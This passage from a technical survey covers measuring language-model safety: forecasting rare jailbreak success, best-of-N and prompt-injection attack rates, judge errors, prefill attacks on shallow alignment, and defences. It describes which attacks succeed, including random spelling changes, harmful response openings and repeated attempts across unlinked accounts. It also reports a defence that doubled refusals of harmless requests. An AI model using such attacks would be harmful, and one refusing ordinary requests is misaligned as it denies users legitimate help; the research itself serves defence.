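Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies the riskiest prompt's −ln q by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a q of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a q of 10⁻⁴, so that −ln q has fallen by a third. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the highest q will be about 0.2% in 10,000 prompts, 1.7% in 100,000 and 6.5% in a million. A tester who saw no q above 1 in 10,000 in 1,000 prompts could thus predict that some user will find a prompt that works about once in 15 tries.

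Jones and colleagues tested this with prompts asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude 3-era models and their base versions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk in sets of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

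Underestimating the worst prompt is more dangerous than overestimating it, since it could lead a developer to release a model that needs more work. The Gumbel method tends to overestimate, but its forecast was still too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time because it relies on typical prompts to predict extreme ones.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling. A model can give the same instructions in many other words, so this probability may be far below q. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled responses and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest risk would exceed 50%. Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to estimate q better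 for such forecasts.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the two methods estimate different quantities. Importance sampling estimates the probability of a particular rare event, whereas the Gumbel method predicts how the worst case grows with the number of prompts. In their tests, Jones and colleagues increased the number of prompts by at most three orders of magnitude and always drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source.

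### How success grows with repeated attempts

An attacker may keep trying one particular request until it succeeds. If every request in a test had the same chance q of success per attempt, the share that succeed within N attempts would be 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. In practice, some requests succeed easily and others hardly ever, so this share grows more slowly with N.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive a formula for this. They treat each request's chance of success, θ, as a draw from a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, a and b, set its average, a/(a + b), and its spread. In their tests, each attempt includes writing a new attack prompt, sampling a response and judging it, so θ depends on all three steps.

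For a request with a given θ, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives

∫ (1 − θ)ᴺ × θᵃ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ / B(a, b) dθ = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)

The integral runs from 0 to 1, and B is the Beta function, which can be written with the gamma function as B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b). The gamma function extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. Substituting it in gives the exact share of requests that never succeed:

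[Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + N) / Γ(a + b + N)]

For large N, the second bracket is close to N⁻ᵃ. The share of requests that succeed at least once is therefore

success at N ≈ 1 − [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × N⁻ᵃ

The table uses a = 0.5 and b = 10, for which Γ(a + b)/Γ(b) is 3.12, and compares the result with a test in which every request has the same average risk.

| Attempts per request | All requests equal | Beta spread, exact | Beta spread, approximate |
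|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% | not usable |
| 10 | 38.6% | 29.7% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 96.9% | 96.9% |

The easiest requests succeed in the first few attempts, leaving the hard ones. The approximation fails at small N when b is this large. Replacing N with N + b + (a − 1)/2 corrects most of the error and gives 4.8% for a single attempt.

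The parameter a controls how fast the share of requests that have never succeeded falls with more attempts. When a is 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many attempts. When a is 0.16, the value Feng and colleagues fitted for one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, it takes about 76 times as many. The formula therefore implies that a small a means slow growth, although Feng and colleagues at one point associate it with fast growth.

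A test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, shows a similar curve. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attack had the same 4.7% chance of success on each attempt, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100, so applying the simple formula to the single-attempt rate would greatly overestimate the risk at 100.

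The opposite mistake comes from measuring each request separately and trusting the zeros. If a request fails in all 100 test attempts, its observed rate is zero, and the simple formula then predicts that it will fail forever. Feng and colleagues instead fit a and b to the success counts for all requests together. They then start from the measured success at n attempts and project forward:

success at N ≈ 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n/N)ᵃ

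They tested this on 159 harmful requests with three automated attacks, two target models and two judges, running each request 10,000 times to establish the true rates. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Using each request's observed rate instead gave an average error of 12.04 points. The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs for a given success rate. In one case it predicted 466 attempts for 95% success, and the true number was 484.

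A ranking of attacks based on one attempt can reverse with more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that trains a model to write adversarial text did better at first than random changes to spelling and capitals. The random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model.

The Beta distribution fitted nine of the 12 combinations acceptably in statistical tests. Poor fits tended to occur when too many requests almost always failed or almost always succeeded. A Beta distribution with positive parameters also implies that every request eventually succeeds. If a safeguard makes 20% of requests impossible, success can never exceed 80%, but a developer can't tell from 100 failed attempts whether a request is impossible or works once in 10,000 tries. The method underestimated the risk more often than it overestimated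 it, so developers should treat its forecasts as somewhat optimistic.

The Beta formula applies when an attacker keeps trying the same request. If each attempt uses a new request drawn at random, only the average risk matters, and the chance of at least one success follows the "all requests equal" column. In the example, 100 attempts on one randomly chosen request produce at least one success 70% of the time, while single attempts on 100 different requests do so 99% of the time. An evaluator should use the average risk to estimate the chance of any harmful output from a service, and the spread across requests to estimate the risk from a determined attacker with a single goal.

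### Judge errors at low rates

All of these estimates depend on a judge, and even an accurate one can fail when harm is rare. Let s be the share of harmful responses that the judge flags and f the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is then

m = s × q + f × (1 − q)

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which the true rate q and the judge's false positive rate f are both 0.1%, and the judge's sensitivity s is 90%. The measured rate is 0.19%, nearly double the true rate, and about half of the flagged items are harmless. If q were one in a million, the same judge would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real case.

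Solving the equation for q gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model judges:

q = (m − f) / (s − f)

It is hard to estimate f precisely enough. If the judge flags none of 1,000 responses that people have labelled harmless, the true f could still be as high as 0.3%, which is more than the measured rate of 0.19%. The data would then be consistent with any q from zero to about 0.2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in both the human-labelled sample and the test.

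False alarms are a particular problem when counting requests with at least one harmful response. With 10,000 responses per request, a false-alarm rate of only 2 in 100,000 would flag 18% of requests that had no harmful responses, about the share that Angell and colleagues report for Olmo-3-7B. The responses flagged in their study may still be harmful, but people should read them before anyone relies on the figure.

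Importance sampling can increase the error caused by a false alarm. The original model produces refusals more often than the proposal does, so refusals have large weights. In the earlier example, a typical refusal has a weight of 1.25, so if the judge wrongly flagged one refusal among the 500 samples, it would add 0.25% to the estimate, 25 times the true probability. Checking the flagged responses with the largest weights first would catch the most damaging mistakes. But importance sampling also helps to measure s, because it supplies many more harmful responses.

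Missed harm is harder to detect. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out customer transactions, examined a judge that caught only about 18% to 22% of the kinds of defect present. If such a judge reported a rate of 10%, the true rate could be between 29% and 56%. A reported rate of 0% would not by itself put an upper limit on the true rate, because the judge might be missing an entire type of failure. People would have to read a sample of the responses the judge had passed.

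### Severity, changing users and blocked attempts

An evaluator can account for severity by estimating the chance that a response exceeds a given severity level. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) does this for excessively long or repetitive output, using a series of rising thresholds. If one in ten prompts passes the first threshold, and one in ten of those that pass each threshold also passes the next, the chance of passing four thresholds is 1 in 10,000. The tester can estimate this without relying on luck to find such rare cases. The method needs no access to the model's weights, and the study applied it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Applying it to harm would require a trustworthy severity score, and Feng and colleagues' formula would need to be extended because it allows only success or failure.

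Users' queries also differ from test prompts. Most users are not trying to cause harm, and Feng and colleagues show how to adjust for this. If 1% of queries are attempts at a particular harmful request, 100,000 queries contain about 1,000 attempts, and the formula uses the smaller number. But attackers learn from failure and share what works. A single new jailbreak can raise q for thousands of prompts at once, and none of the forecasts described here account for that.

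Services can also respond to failed attempts. Suppose an attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and each failure carries a 10% chance that the service blocks the account. The chance of success before a block is

0.01 / [1 − (0.99 × 0.90)] = 9.2%

Without blocking, an attacker who made 500 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. With blocking, an attacker with 20 accounts would still have about an 85% chance if the service did not link the accounts. The value of blocking therefore depends on how well a service detects attempts and links accounts, which a test of the model alone does not measure.

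### Repeated attempts in 2026 system cards

By 2026, some developers' system cards included safety results for repeated attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which an automated attacker converses with the model and adapts to its answers. With a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI ran this test without its production classifiers. It also trained the model to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as high risk, so q can fall during a series of attempts.

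For prompt injection, the same card gives an average instead. The model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 0.21% is compatible with very different risks over 100 independent attempts. An attacker would succeed in 0.21% of scenarios if all the failures came from a few scenarios where every attack works, but in 19% if the risk were the same in every scenario. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that OpenAI's percentages for the earlier model measure successful attempts in its tests, not the probability of a breach in production.

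Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates results by number of attempts, setting and safeguards. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack on the model while it operated a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt without safeguards. By 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, a difference that an average across the two settings would have hidden.

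Other Anthropic figures are harder to convert into a risk over many attempts. In a browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. It reported that 1.4% of all attacks succeeded against its improved safeguards, but we can't calculate from that figure how many environments the attacker eventually breached.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a general test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. It also reports no successes across 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what users encounter, zero successes would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers do not choose scenarios at random, so their success rate could be higher.

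## Testing whether a model recovers from a bad start

A model cannot delete a token it has written, so it can recover from a bad start only through what it writes next. To test recovery, an evaluator fixes the opening of a response and measures how the model continues. Ordinary refusal tests provide little evidence about recovery, because most of the responses they collect open with a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested a chat model that refused almost every harmful request. When the first ten tokens of its response were fixed to a harmful opening, the model gave harmful responses to about half of the requests.

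### Exposure bias

Exposure bias is the mismatch between teacher forcing, where the model always continues real text, and generation, where it must continue its own output, including any mistakes.

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) treats this as a problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying recorded examples from an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's action at each step. With a suitable loss, this is the same as teacher forcing.

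Suppose a program has a 0.1% chance of leaving the expert's path at each step and can never return. On average, it spends about 5 steps off the path in a 100-step run and about 19 in a 200-step run. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of steps off the path. This quadratic growth was the worst case for behaviour cloning in older theory.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the damage need not grow this way with the logarithmic loss, which language models use. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, the expected shortfall in reward is at most proportional to

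R × log|Π| / n

Here R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate models, and n is the number of example sequences. The length of the sequences does not appear in the formula, roughly because the loss on a whole text is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so reducing it brings the model's distribution over whole texts closer to the data's. For example, if the KL divergence over whole texts is 0.02, the model's probability of producing any given kind of text differs from the data's by at most 10 percentage points, however long the texts are.

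The theorem assumes that one of the candidate models matches the expert exactly, that the model uses the same parameters at every step, and that the total reward doesn't grow with length. Human writers also don't always choose the same next word. For experts who act partly at random, Foster and colleagues show that the damage can still grow quadratically when every step earns a reward, although it grows only linearly if mistakes are recoverable in a certain sense.

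Experiments on language models have given mixed results. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that generating from the model's own text caused a limited loss of quality that did not grow with the length of the prefix, and that the models often recovered by themselves. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* found that errors did accumulate, and that perplexity did not reflect this. Evaluators compute perplexity on real text, so a low value is weak evidence that a model continues well after its own mistakes.

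### Whether errors compound

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, has given the best-known argument that errors must compound. In a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun defined e as the probability that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time and an answer of 1,000 tokens 0.004% of the time. LeCun concluded that autoregressive models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." without a major redesign, and repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

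The algebra is correct, but Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that it depends on three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. A participant in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* had already objected to the third. A model that reasons in writing can make a wrong estimate and then correct it, so its chance of being wrong can fall as well as rise.

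Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model that allows recovery. Suppose that at each token, an on-track response goes off track with probability e, and an off-track response returns with probability r. As the response gets longer, the probability that it is on track approaches r/(e + r), which is about 91% if e is 1% and r is 10%. If r is zero, the probability approaches zero, as LeCun predicts. Recovery is less valuable for harmful text than for a calculation, because a later correction doesn't remove what the user has already read.

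In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) challenge the first assumption, arguing that a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, account for most of the risk of error. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens, each with a 5% chance of error, and every other token is always right. The answer is correct 36% of the time, about the same as if every token had a 0.1% chance of error. If the answer doubles to 2,000 tokens but still has only 20 key tokens, it is still correct 36% of the time. With the uniform error rate, the figure falls to 14%.

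This works only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues assume but do not measure. They also cite an estimate that about 9% of tokens are key. If that share stayed fixed, the probability of a correct output would still fall exponentially with length, but more slowly.

*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) re-examined five papers that people often cite as evidence that reliability falls steeply with length. Each had measured the fall against something other than the number of tokens. The study of multiplication that LeCun's slide cites, for example, measured it against the number of steps in the calculation. Long tasks often contain more such steps, so models may still be less reliable on them in practice.

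Errors that are not independent can also make models do worse than LeCun's formula predicts. *LongProc* (2025), a benchmark of long structured outputs, found that the error rate per item generally rose as the output got longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found one reason for this kind of decline. In its test, models received a list of words, each with a number, and at every turn they looked up one word and added its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

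The researchers then replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters did almost perfectly after an error-free history, but also got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Like a repetition loop, it probably comes from training that rewards continuing whatever pattern the context contains.

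Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another possible reason is that the reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the context. Removing earlier turns also helped models that did not reason, which supports the second explanation.

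In a single turn, GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy. Under LeCun's assumptions, that would require an error rate, e, of about 1 in 10,000 per step. His formula therefore sets no fixed limit on useful length, because better training can lower e and reasoning can let the model correct some errors.

### Early mistakes that persist

A wrong answer at the start of a response can lead a model to make more false claims to support it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then explained with at least one false claim. When asked about these mistakes separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models could therefore have avoided most of these false claims, but starting with a wrong answer made the claims likely.

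Long reasoning doesn't always prevent this. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined 484 wrong answers from four open models and classified 89% as thinking traps, where the model commits to an early mistake and builds on it. The share was 93% for a model with 4 billion parameters and 80% for the largest, gpt-oss-120b. These figures cover only wrong answers, so they don't measure how often a model made an early mistake and recovered from it.

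Inserting an error gives a better measure of recovery. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into the written reasoning of several models. On school mathematics problems, models in the R1 family reached the right final answer with the error still in their reasoning 55% to 78% of the time. They openly corrected it in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B openly recovered in 42.7% of these problems and in 81.9% of problems from a harder set. An evaluator who searched only for explicit corrections would have missed most of the R1 models' recoveries.

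A model can fail to recover because it does not detect its error or because it cannot repair it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four small open models and concluded that detection was the main obstacle. The models were also poor at repair, solving fewer than 40% of problems even when the researchers had located the error for them. But adding a statement of low confidence to the reasoning steered the models away from wrong paths, which suggests that a separate monitor could find errors and prompt the model to reconsider.

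In left-to-right generation, an early mistake can make the rest of the text worse, but the model can still recover. How well it recovers seems to depend largely on its training, so an evaluator needs to measure recovery for each model and each kind of mistake.

### Shallow alignment

Shallow alignment is safety training that changes a model's probabilities mainly at the first few tokens of a response. The term comes from Qi and colleagues, who tested models on 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to judge the responses. The base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers began its response with the first few words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. For the base version of Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to as little as 1.0%.

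Both base models had evidently learned from ordinary text how refusals continue. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by making the opening of a refusal very likely, without changing much else. To check whether chat models had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared them with their base versions on a set of harmful responses. At each position k they calculated

KL(π_chat(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁))

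where x is the request and y₁, …, yₖ₋₁ is the harmful response so far. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. After a harmful opening, the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model with no safety training.

They then began the chat model's response with the opening of a harmful one and let the model continue. The table gives the attack success rate for the original Llama 2 chat model and for a version they had trained to recover from such openings.

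| Harmful tokens at the start | Original chat model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

These rates help explain why decoding settings can matter so much for a shallowly aligned model. Let b be the chance that a sampled response opens harmfully, and c the chance that it then continues harmfully. If we ignore responses that open harmlessly and turn harmful later, the probability of harmful output is b × c. With b at 1 in 1,000 and c at 57%, that is about 1 in 1,750. If a higher temperature raised b to 5%, the probability would be 2.9% for the original model, but 0.2% if c were 4.5%. An ordinary refusal test measures only the product, so a model with a high c can still pass if its b is low.

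Qi and colleagues trace shallow alignment to the training data. People who write example responses don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own responses, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening. If such openings occur once in 100,000 responses, what the model writes after them can change its average reward by at most 1/100,000 of the reward's range, so training does little to improve that text.

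### Why training changes the first tokens most

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, based on how training adjusts a model. For a token with probability p, the loss is −log p, and its derivative with respect to that token's logit is p − 1. Training therefore pushes the logit up strongly when p is 0.01, where the derivative is −0.99, and hardly changes it when p is 0.99, where the derivative is −0.01.

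Autoregressive consistency is a model's tendency to continue a response in the direction it has already taken. Once a refusal has begun, the base model predicts the rest of it with some confidence, so training on the whole refusal mostly changes the opening. The same confidence makes a harmful continuation hard to change, because when one token already has almost all the probability, a small shift in the logits barely changes the distribution.

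Their theorem covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. It assumes that, far enough into every response in the safety data, the base model gives the next token a probability arbitrarily close to 1. If training takes a limited number of small steps and certain derivatives stay bounded, the trained model's predictions later in a response remain close to the base model's.

The assumption is very strong, since a refusal or a harmful answer can continue in many ways. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this and offer weaker evidence. They measured the probabilities that two base Llama models gave to the tokens of 256 refusals and 256 harmful responses. The average probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. They argue that values of around 0.5 are high for open-ended text.

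However, at a probability of 0.5 the derivative is still −0.5, half its maximum size, and a response has many more late tokens than early ones. Training may still concentrate on the opening, because an average of 0.5 could combine many near-certain tokens with a few uncertain ones. But the measurements support a weaker tendency than the almost complete suppression in the theorem. The theorem also depends partly on its limit on training steps, and it doesn't cover training that moves the parameters further.

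*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) also argues that training signals concentrate on early tokens, but for different reasons. The first is that an early token influences every later prediction, so the parameters that affect it receive signals from many terms of the loss. The second is that later tokens depend on longer chains of context, which weakens their signals. The second reason is less convincing because a transformer, the usual design for a language model, processes all the positions of a training text in parallel, so a late token's training signal does not have to travel back through each earlier prediction in turn.

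An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by comparing the gradients of early and late tokens that have the same probability. The gradients should be similar in size if confidence is the cause, but smaller for the late tokens if position is the cause.

Bach and colleagues look for incomplete training by counting "base-favored tokens", which are more probable under the base model than under the chat model. At later positions they count about 35 in harmful contexts and 25 in harmless ones. The most frequent are formatting and punctuation tokens. The count is hard to interpret because each model's probabilities add up to 1, so any difference between the models makes some tokens more probable under the base model.

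Their intervention on these tokens gives stronger evidence. At each step, they lowered the logit of each base-favored token by α × (z_base − z_chat), where z is the token's logit under each model and α sets the strength. When the response started with four harmful tokens, the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most scores on general benchmarks changed by less than two points. So the chat model's later predictions must already have differed from the base model's in a safer direction, and enlarging that difference was enough to prevent most harmful continuations. This result would fit either explanation of shallow alignment.

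### Training a model to recover

The recovery training in the first table used 256 examples, each consisting of a harmful request, a harmful response and a refusal. Qi and colleagues placed the first k tokens of the harmful response before the refusal and minimised

−log π(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens)

Half of the time k was zero, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The training data also included ordinary instructions so that the model would stay useful. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training also cut the success rate of attacks that vary the decoding settings, from 54.9% to 11.3% on the same instructions. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the effects of the training.

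Training on recovery examples seems to move the weakness further into the response without removing it. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Gemma 2 9B trained this way. After 500 harmful tokens, it refused 47% to 61% of the time across four sets of requests. The original model refused at most 1.3% of the time, so the training still helped with harmful openings five times as long as those it had covered.

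*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) inserted artificial errors into reasoning and trained models to correct them. The models learned to correct the artificial errors but not the ones they were prone to make themselves. Recovery examples also use harmful text that the model did not write, so the same could happen with harmful openings. A recovery test should therefore include bad starts sampled from the model under test.

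Lyu and colleagues found that a response can also become harmful after a safe opening. They trained the Llama 2 chat model further in three ways, then tested it with harmful text placed at the start of the response or partway through a refusal. The table gives attack success rates for 25 and 100 harmful tokens.

| Further training | Start, 25 | Start, 100 | Partway, 25 | Partway, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
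| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery examples | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Disruptions at any position | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The third method places harmful text at 32 random positions in a refusal, finds the position where the model is most likely to continue the harmful text, and trains the model to return to the refusal from there. It did much better against disruptions partway through but no better against bad starts. Both recovery methods trained with 50 harmful tokens, and both let through about a fifth of the attacks that began with 100 harmful tokens. Each method did best on the type of disruption it had trained on, so an evaluator should also test positions and lengths that the training did not cover.

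Bach and colleagues turned their decoding method into a training method, which avoids running two models at once. It reduced the success rate of prefill attacks on the Llama 2 chat model from 23.0% to 0.5%. Training on recovery examples reduced it to 0.8%, which is nearly the same. The starting rate was much lower than in Qi and colleagues' test, which shows that these figures depend strongly on the set-up.

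Curriculum training changes the order of the examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) counts a training pair as easy if the untrained model's answer is already closer to the safe response than to the unsafe one. Training moves from easy pairs to hard ones in three stages. At the end of each stage, the current model becomes the reference for measuring further change. Across three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, this method reduced the rate of harmful responses to unfamiliar requests by 13.6 percentage points and the success rate of five kinds of attack by 16.5 points. It also extended the effect of safety training beyond the first few tokens.

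The attack figure averages several methods, including prefill, so it isn't comparable with the rates in the table. Kumar and colleagues also started from models whose safety training others had removed, and they adjusted only a small set of added parameters. It is not yet clear how much the method would add to a developer's full training process. Part of the benefit of any such training may come from better data. In one popular dataset, 82% of the responses labelled as better were unsafe, and the researchers removed the pairs containing them before training.

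Another approach is to leave alignment shallow and protect the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues added a penalty for changing the first five tokens' probabilities during fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the Llama 2 chat model gave harmful responses 4.6% of the time with the penalty and 88.9% without it. This could help a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, but anyone who has the weights can train without the penalty.

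### Checking for harm during the response

Any-Depth Alignment tries to restore refusals without retraining the model. Chat software marks the start of each assistant turn with a few special tokens, and in safety training refusals usually come straight after them. Zhang and colleagues found that reinserting these tokens partway through a harmful response often made the model refuse. Their first method reinserts them at intervals, such as every 100 tokens, in a separate copy of the response. If the next 20 tokens the model generates in the copy contain a refusal, the program stops the original response and returns the refusal.

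Their second method applies a linear classifier to the model's internal activations at the inserted tokens to decide whether the response is harmful. The classifier was more than 99.5% accurate on validation data. In tests on open models, the method stopped nearly all harmful responses, even after 2,500 harmful tokens. As in the snowballing result, the model held information about the problem that did not affect its next token.

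The check limits harm after a bad start but does not prevent one, so a user may see some harmful text before the first check. False alarms can also add up over a long reply. A 3,000-token reply would receive 30 checks, and if each had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the program would interrupt 14% of harmless replies of that length. Zhang and colleagues report almost no unnecessary refusals on ordinary benchmarks, but a service that produces long replies should measure false alarms per reply. Anyone who runs an open model can also leave the check out.

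Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, build a similar check into the model. They train it to classify both the request and the text it has generated so far as safe or unsafe, and the result influences generation. They report better resistance to several attacks with less than 20% extra computation. As with any such classifier, the protection depends on how well it recognises kinds of harm that were missing from its training data.

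In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the opening's influence on the rest of a response as a defence. Their model begins each response by assessing the user's intent and stating a decision, such as to comply or refuse, then writes a reply that follows from it. Reinforcement learning rewards either the correct decision, which a simple rule can check, or a final reply that a separate model judges safe. They tested the model on conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages.

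| Model and reward | Safe responses to multi-turn attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% |
| Llama, decision reward | 90.4% | 20.4% |
| Llama, judge reward | 92.9% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3, decision reward | 93.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3, judge reward | 87.6% | 16.8% |

Safety improved greatly, but refusals of harmless requests at least doubled. The trained models also did less well against attacks written by people, responding safely to between 58.5% and 75.2% of them. Because the reply follows the stated decision, the defence depends on the model writing that decision itself. Good results on multi-turn attacks therefore don't show that the defence would work when someone else controls the start of the output.

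### Whether current models still show the effect

Many of the remedies above were tested on models from 2023 and 2024, but newer models have shown the same weakness. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 25 harmful tokens at the start reduced refusals from nearly 100% to below 10%, including for gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from the same year, was more resistant but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. Reinserting the turn markers restored its refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, found that all the major open-weight models of the time were still vulnerable, although some reasoning models were partially resistant.

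These studies don't establish whether the leading closed models of late 2026 recover better. Outside researchers have fewer ways to find out, since some commercial interfaces no longer accept a prefill. A model can still start badly because of unlucky sampling or a misleading conversation, so developers have reason to run the test internally.

Tests of recovery should score refusals and harmful continuations separately. Zhang and colleagues searched the 50 tokens after the bad start for refusal phrases, whereas Qi and colleagues had a judge decide whether the response was harmful. A model that drops the harmful subject without refusing would fail Zhang's test but pass Qi's. A model that continues harmfully for 60 tokens and then refuses would also fail Zhang's test, because the refusal comes too late. Its result on Qi's test would depend on how the judge treated the harmful text before the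 refusal.

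## Testing for training text that can be drawn out

An evaluator can also test whether a model has memorised text by fixing the opening of its response. The evaluator supplies the first part of a training passage and checks whether the model continues with the rest. A model that refuses every dangerous request can still fail this test by reproducing a private phone number or several pages of a novel.

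### Why likelihood training rewards memorising

Suppose a training passage has 50 tokens, and a model that has learned the language but not memorised the passage gives each token a probability of 0.3. The passage then adds 60.2 to the total loss. If the model memorises the passage and gives each token a probability of 0.97, the passage adds only 1.5. The reduction is the same for every copy in the training data, so memorising a passage that appears 1,000 times reduces the total loss 1,000 times as much as memorising one that appears once.

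Models are also more likely to memorise distinctive text. A common opening such as "I am" has many different continuations in the training data, so the model lowers its loss by spreading probability over them. When an opening occurs in only one book, the loss is lowest if the model gives all the probability to the single continuation found there.

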